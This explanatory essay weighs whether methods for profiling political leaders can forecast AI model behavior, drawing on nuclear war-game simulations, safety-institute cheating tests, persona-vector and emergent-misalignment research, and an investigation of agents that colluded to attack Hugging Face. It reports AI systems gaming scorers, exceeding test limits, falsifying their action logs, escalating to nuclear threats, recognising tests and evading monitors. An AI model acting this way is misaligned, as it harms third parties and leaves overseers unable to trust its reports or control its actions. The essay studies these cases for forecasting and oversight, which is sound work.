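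Claude's average also doesn't show that its announcements, like Kennedy's speeches, were least reliable when an opponent most needed to rely on them. For actions well below the use of nuclear weapons, its announcements matched what it did 84 per cent of the time. In the middle of the scale, 70 per cent of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced, as were 60 per cent near the top.

Payne calls this deception, but he writes in an appendix that each model saw its opponent's announcement only after both had moved. If so, a false announcement couldn't mislead the opponent about that turn's action and could only affect the announcing model's reputation on later turns.

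GPT-5.2 changed most under a deadline. The median of its highest actions in each game rose from 175, which is nuclear posturing without any use of weapons, to 900. Its conduct over many earlier turns misled its opponents. In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

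Two of GPT-5.2's games ended in all-out nuclear war, but Payne is inconsistent about whether the model chose it. He writes in the main text that the model chose less extreme actions, which a rule simulating accidents then raised to the maximum, but in some footnotes he describes all-out war as the model's own choice.

The change in GPT-5.2's win–loss record is weaker evidence than it looks because its opponents differed. Three of its four games without a deadline were against Claude, the strongest player in such games, while five of its eight with a deadline were against Gemini. The change in its actions is more convincing, because it escalated at least as far in every deadline game as in any game without one. But only some scenarios had deadlines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

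### A disposition or the wording of the prompt?

Payne's games support both ways of interpreting a model's profile. Different models behaved differently in the same scenario, a crisis over an alliance. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signaling. Claude and Gemini reached a strategic nuclear threat, and their game ended in 16 turns. Payne also had the models change sides, and their styles persisted, so the styles can't have come from the wording of a role.

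Some of the models' descriptions of themselves, however, echoed the roles they were given. Payne's briefing described one of the two leaders, Premier Beta, as unpredictable and "intuitive with bravado". Gemini, playing Beta, wrote that it projected an image of "unpredictable bravado". Claude also wrote about its "unpredictable reputation" when it played Beta. A profiler who took these remarks as insight into Gemini's character would be mistaking the briefing's description of Beta for a description of Gemini.

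The rules of the game also gave any model that was trying to win a reason to escalate, whatever its disposition, because the side that acted more aggressively on each turn gained territory. This may help explain why no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. An analyst who predicted that the models would never concede would have been right every time, without a profile of any of them.

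Contreras found something similar with questionnaires. The apparent stability of a model's disposition came partly from the form of the question. A model's answers hardly changed when he repeated a question in the same form. But when he asked about the same tendencies through short scenarios, the models' ranking was unrelated to their ranking on direct statements (an average correlation of −0.07).

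### Could anyone score a model's operational code?

Nobody appears to have published a study that scores a language model's own operational code. The Xiamen University project would score only the models' imitations of presidents. The nearest published work is probably *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), in which Smolin and Wilder tested how well they could predict models' outputs by inferring an underlying belief. They found that describing highly capable models as having beliefs is useful, and that the outputs of more capable models are generally more predictable in this way. They did not ask George's questions about whether politics is hostile or how far a leader can control events.

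The models in Payne's games wrote about 780,000 words of strategic reasoning, which would contain roughly 25,000 codable verbs at the rate Luengas found in political speeches. But Payne told each model that its rival was either an ideological adversary or an imperialist power, so a low P-1 score, which indicates a hostile view of the world, would partly measure his description of the rival.

A fair test would therefore need text from outside the games. Researchers could ask each model about many international disputes, giving it no role and wording each question several ways. If scores varied as much between wordings as between models, there would be no point in continuing the test. The researchers would also need a norming group of other models, and would have to code all the text with the same program.

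The researchers would then have to publish their forecasts before any games took place. They might predict, for example, that models with higher I-1 scores (a stronger preference for cooperation) would escalate less. Each model should play both sides of every scenario many times, with and without a deadline. Payne's three models are too few to settle the question, however many games they play. The researchers would need about 29 models for a four in five chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between scores and conduct, and about 85 for a correlation of 0.3.

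Finally, the scores would have to predict better than simpler methods do. One is to assume that every model will do what the average model does. Another is to ask the model directly how it would act in the crisis. The hardest to beat would probably be predicting from the model's own conduct in earlier games, which researchers can record without scoring verbs.

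## What can be learned about an AI model that cannot be learned about a leader?

Researchers can estimate an AI model's propensity to do a particular thing by giving copies of it the same task many times and measuring the share of runs in which it does so. The results differ between runs because a model normally chooses its words partly at random. Saddam Hussein, by contrast, had to decide only once whether to leave Kuwait by 15 January 1991, and nobody could return him to December to see whether he would make the same choice again.

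Researchers can measure an AI model's tendencies more precisely than any profiler has known a foreign leader's. The British government's AI Security Institute, for example, measured how often models broke the rules in tests of hacking skill. Each model had to find a hidden string of text in a simulated computer system by a permitted route. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models sometimes tried to get around the rules. GPT-5.4 did so in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1 per cent, and Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, 7.8 per cent. If the runs were independent, the margin of error for GPT-5.4 is about 3 percentage points either way.

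Even someone who knows the exact rate can't be sure what the model will do next time. But a company that uses a model runs it constantly, so it deals with a series of acts, like those Epstein studied, rather than a single one.

### Two tests, two rankings

In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported on simulations with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model. Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, tampering with software that other people's programs depend on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. According to The Next Web, it did so in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had switched off OpenAI's filters against hacking, so ordinary customers would not see these rates. Even at Sol's rate, the chance of at least one attack in ten independent runs is about 48 per cent (1 − 0.937¹⁰). At Astra's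 rate, it is about 97 per cent.

OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order from the institute's. The security company Socket's blog post *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI as saying that Sol went beyond the authorized target 48 per cent of the time and Astra 0 per cent. Which model seems more restrained therefore depends on which results one has seen. Both results may be right, because the models may differ in which situations lead them to break the rules, just as Mischel's two aggressive men differed in whom they bullied.

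More runs don't solve this problem. OpenAI also ran a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its programming tool. A sample that large makes the margin of error tiny, but only for tasks like those. Finding no violations also doesn't mean that they can't happen. A tester who sees none in 300 runs can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 1 per cent.

Rates also depend on the instructions. In another set of tests, UK AISI gave models access to the real internet. In 10 of 122 runs, agents (models working on their own) took 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these in its 43 runs, and Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. OpenAI notes that the institute had not explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet and considers this a possible cause. The software developer Simon Willison found the behavior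 entirely unsurprising, given the internet access and the missing filters.

This is Greenstein's question of actor dispensability. If any capable model would have done the same, a profile of Mythos 5 adds nothing. The counts suggest that the model mattered. If the two models were equally prone to such actions, Sol would account for at most one of the ten runs only about 2 per cent of the time. This assumes that both models had similar tasks.

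### A character that somebody wrote down

Leites could only assume that the Politburo had absorbed Lenin's doctrine. An analyst of AI models has better evidence, because some developers publish descriptions of the character they want their models to have. OpenAI has its Model Spec and Anthropic has a constitution for Claude, and both companies use these documents in training. The analyst can read the doctrine and knows that it was taught, but still has to find out how much of it the model learned.

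Some of a model's character doesn't come from the developer's plan. Anthropic's *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how Claude once promised to deliver snacks to the company's staff itself, dressed in a blazer and tie, and offers an explanation for such behavior. A model first learns to continue enormous amounts of text, much of it about people, and so learns to simulate many characters. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If this is right, a forecaster can reasonably ask what a character of that kind would do in a new situation, as a reader might with a character in a novel. Marks, Lindsey and Olah acknowledge that they are unsure how complete this account is.

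### Finding a trait inside the model

As a model reads and writes, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Chen and colleagues showed in 2025 how to find a pattern in these numbers that corresponds to a trait, which they called a persona vector. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the procedure:

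1. The researchers choose a trait, such as "evil", and write one instruction that calls for it and another that calls for its opposite.
2. The model answers the same questions under both instructions. Asked about a neighbor's lost wallet, for example, the "evil" version advises keeping the cash and returning the wallet empty.
3. Another model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the intended trait and for coherence. The researchers discard answers that fall short on either.
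4. They average the activations at one layer of the model over the evil answers, and then over the harmless ones.
5. They subtract the harmless average from the evil one. The difference is the persona vector.

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but suppose there were only two. If the evil answers average (5, 2) and the harmless ones (1, 2), the vector is (4, 0), so only the first number is related to evil. A new answer with activations of (4, 7) is three quarters of the way from harmless to evil. Developers can use this measurement to monitor a model. They can also steer the model by adding a multiple of the vector to its activations as it writes to strengthen the trait, or subtracting one to weaken it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes both uses.

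Researchers can test causes by steering a model, but profilers can't do this with a leader. David Winter could show that power imagery was more common before wars, but he could not increase a leader's desire for power and see whether that leader started a war.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for the vectors at 17 points in the early training of OLMo-3, an open model. They could extract the first ones after 0.22 per cent of that training, and vectors from early stages still steered the finished model. This supports the idea that later training selects a character that already exists. But the vector for evil was near full strength early on, while the one for humor had barely emerged by the end.

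A persona vector for evil comes from a model that has been told to act evil, so its existence doesn't show that the model has any tendency to be evil without being asked. Questionnaires given to models that are playing a role have the same weakness.

### From bad code to a bad character

The best evidence that a model has something like a general character comes from unintended effects of training. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rate in their study as 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions and 6 per cent on a set of 48 fixed in advance. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security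 course, the effect largely disappeared. The model seems to have learned more about the sort of person who would write such code than about the code itself.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect with other kinds of bad training data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance. When they then asked it for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. To find out what had changed inside the model, they used a program that separates its activations into 2.1 million features. They looked for features that had become more active after the training and tested them by steering. The feature that controlled the misconduct most strongly was normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona".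 Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better.

After a model trained on insecure code began giving misaligned answers, further training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced those answers to 0.1 per cent. A leader's character presumably can't change that much in an afternoon, so a profile of a leader stays useful longer than a profile of a model.

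Wang and colleagues also mixed good and bad examples in different proportions. The toxic persona feature rose noticeably when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, but the model still scored zero on the test of misconduct. Misconduct appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice examples or 75 per cent of the code examples were bad. Analysts got no such warning from Putin's operational code scores before Crimea. But the researchers already knew which feature to watch, and a warning threshold set at the 5 per cent level would have flagged models that had passed the test.

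A model that Wang and colleagues trained to cheat on programming problems is more persuasive evidence. It also scored zero on the main test, but its toxic persona feature, which had been found by studying a different kind of misconduct, had risen. The rise was a sign of misconduct that the main test missed, since other tests showed that the model deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often.

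Later work both strengthens and complicates this explanation. Nadaf located a set of persona directions in a smaller open model before any bad training. Blocking them throughout the training cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding them to the untrained-on original model made up to 45.4 per cent of answers misaligned. But blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect on character. Nadaf also couldn't reproduce Betley's contrast in the model's answers. Training on insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent when the same code was presented as teaching material.

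In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues raised the share of misaligned answers to as much as 62 per cent by steering a single feature. Yet training models on harmful documents written by people did not reliably change their character, while training them on artificial questions and answers based on the same documents did. The training method also matters. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), training on insecure code moved a model toward a misaligned persona when the researchers trained a small set of added weights, but away from it when they retrained the whole model.

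Researchers also disagree about what changes in the model. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) treats character as a single hidden variable that governs conduct across tasks, because the misconduct is coherent and persists between tasks. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the model may also become worse at keeping different characters apart. A forecaster would expect consistent malice under the first explanation and more erratic behavior under the second.

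### What the tests and the reasoning may hide

Politicians know when they are speaking in public, and a model can sometimes tell that it is being tested. In one experimental run reported by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, the rate of such awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Suppose a model breaks a rule 10 per cent of the time when it doesn't recognize a test and never when it does. The same rise in awareness would lower its measured rate of rule-breaking from 9.8 to 7.9 per cent, even though its conduct outside tests had not changed. At 90 per cent awareness, the measured rate would be 1 per cent.

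Simulations can also overstate a model's willingness to attack. A model that recognizes a simulation may be more willing to attack an imaginary company because doing so harms nobody. This could explain some of Astra's attacks in the British simulations, but certainly not what agents did on the real internet.

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This resembles the private records that historians have for Saddam and Kennedy, and researchers have far more of it. But Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what appears in its reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, models of this class could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them,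 so it shows that the model can do this but not that it tends to. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra was hiding its reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

Each new version of a model is also a new subject. Putin in 2022 was the same man Dyson profiled in 2001, but a company may replace a model within months, and further training can alter an existing one. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes using AI agents to correct faults in models' behavior, but states that the company did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive training on other tasks.

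### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those went on to attack the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) tried to establish why. Two investigators from METR, an organization that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research had over 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that showed each agent's actions and reasoning.

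Of 100 agents examined that joined the attack during the hour when it drew the most recruits, 97 expressed interest in the program that would score their work, and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. An agent could have several motives, and 21 wrote about helping their peers. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60 per cent.

The attack would be hard to explain without the agents' reasoning. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They had found other ways to produce the right answers, but believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly. They hoped to find out at Hugging Face how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not actually set up any such check of the transcripts. George wrote that a leader's beliefs affect how he diagnoses a situation, and here the investigators could read the mistaken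 diagnosis in the agents' own words.

The claims about motives rest on a long chain of inference, however. The transcripts were too many and too long for METR to read most of them itself, so it gave the work to GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not have time to check the classification of motives carefully. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of Sol. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and could not rule out that Sol had lied. In one case, an agent gave a malicious file an innocent description, and Sol did not make clear that this was deceptive.

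The records were also flawed, because in about 7 per cent of the transcripts agents had falsified some of the entries recording their actions. All the cases METR found were small and obvious experiments, but more skillful falsification would be harder to find. METR couldn't question the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the attackers, because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI had also set the dates under investigation, and the agreed questions did not include whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, objected to these terms and called for the kind of access that air accident investigators have.

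Even so, the conclusion about the scorer is fairly strong, because the agents wrote openly about cheating and what they wrote fits what they spent days doing. METR also found very little reasoning about hiding from people, as opposed to automatic checks. That finding is weaker, since an agent that was good at hiding its intentions from people would also leave little such reasoning.

It is harder to say how much the attack reveals about the agents' character. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. The agents were reading each other's messages, so their choices can't be treated as the results of 533 separate runs. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another, in much the same situation,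 called the attack malicious and stayed out.

If a model is still available, investigators could rerun the episode with solvable tasks, or without the message board, to see which change made the difference, but historians can't rerun the July 1914 crisis under different conditions.

### Character or direct tests?

One argument for measuring a model's character is that developers can't test for situations they haven't imagined. A company can measure how often a model cheats on a hacking test when working alone, but before July 2026 it might not have thought to test what hundreds of agents would do together. Emergent misalignment suggests that a model's tendencies can extend well beyond the tasks in which it acquired them. If so, a company that measured a model's general character could anticipate conduct that no test covers.

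But the same research suggests that "good" and "bad" are too broad to forecast with. When Wang and colleagues strengthened the toxic persona, the model recommended more crimes but did not make more factual errors, which other features controlled. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misconduct varied from question to question. They could partly predict the pattern from the model's activations before the bad training, so a forecaster has to know the model's general character and how it represents each question. The opposite rankings of Sol and Astra are also a reason not to call either one simply the safer model.

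Direct tests also depend on an assumption, namely that the situations a model will meet resemble those in the test. When that is true, they are the better guide because they measure the conduct itself. A persona measurement is most useful as a reason to look further, as with the model that had learned to cheat at programming. To justify relying on it for more than that, researchers would have to use it to forecast what several models will do in a new kind of test more accurately than they could from the models' earlier violations.

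The Hugging Face attack shows how useful a record of past conduct can be. One investigator titled her account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Yet according to METR, OpenAI later disclosed that agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May. Someone who knew that in June could have forecast, without any theory of the agents' character, that they would find one another again, though probably not that they would attack another company.
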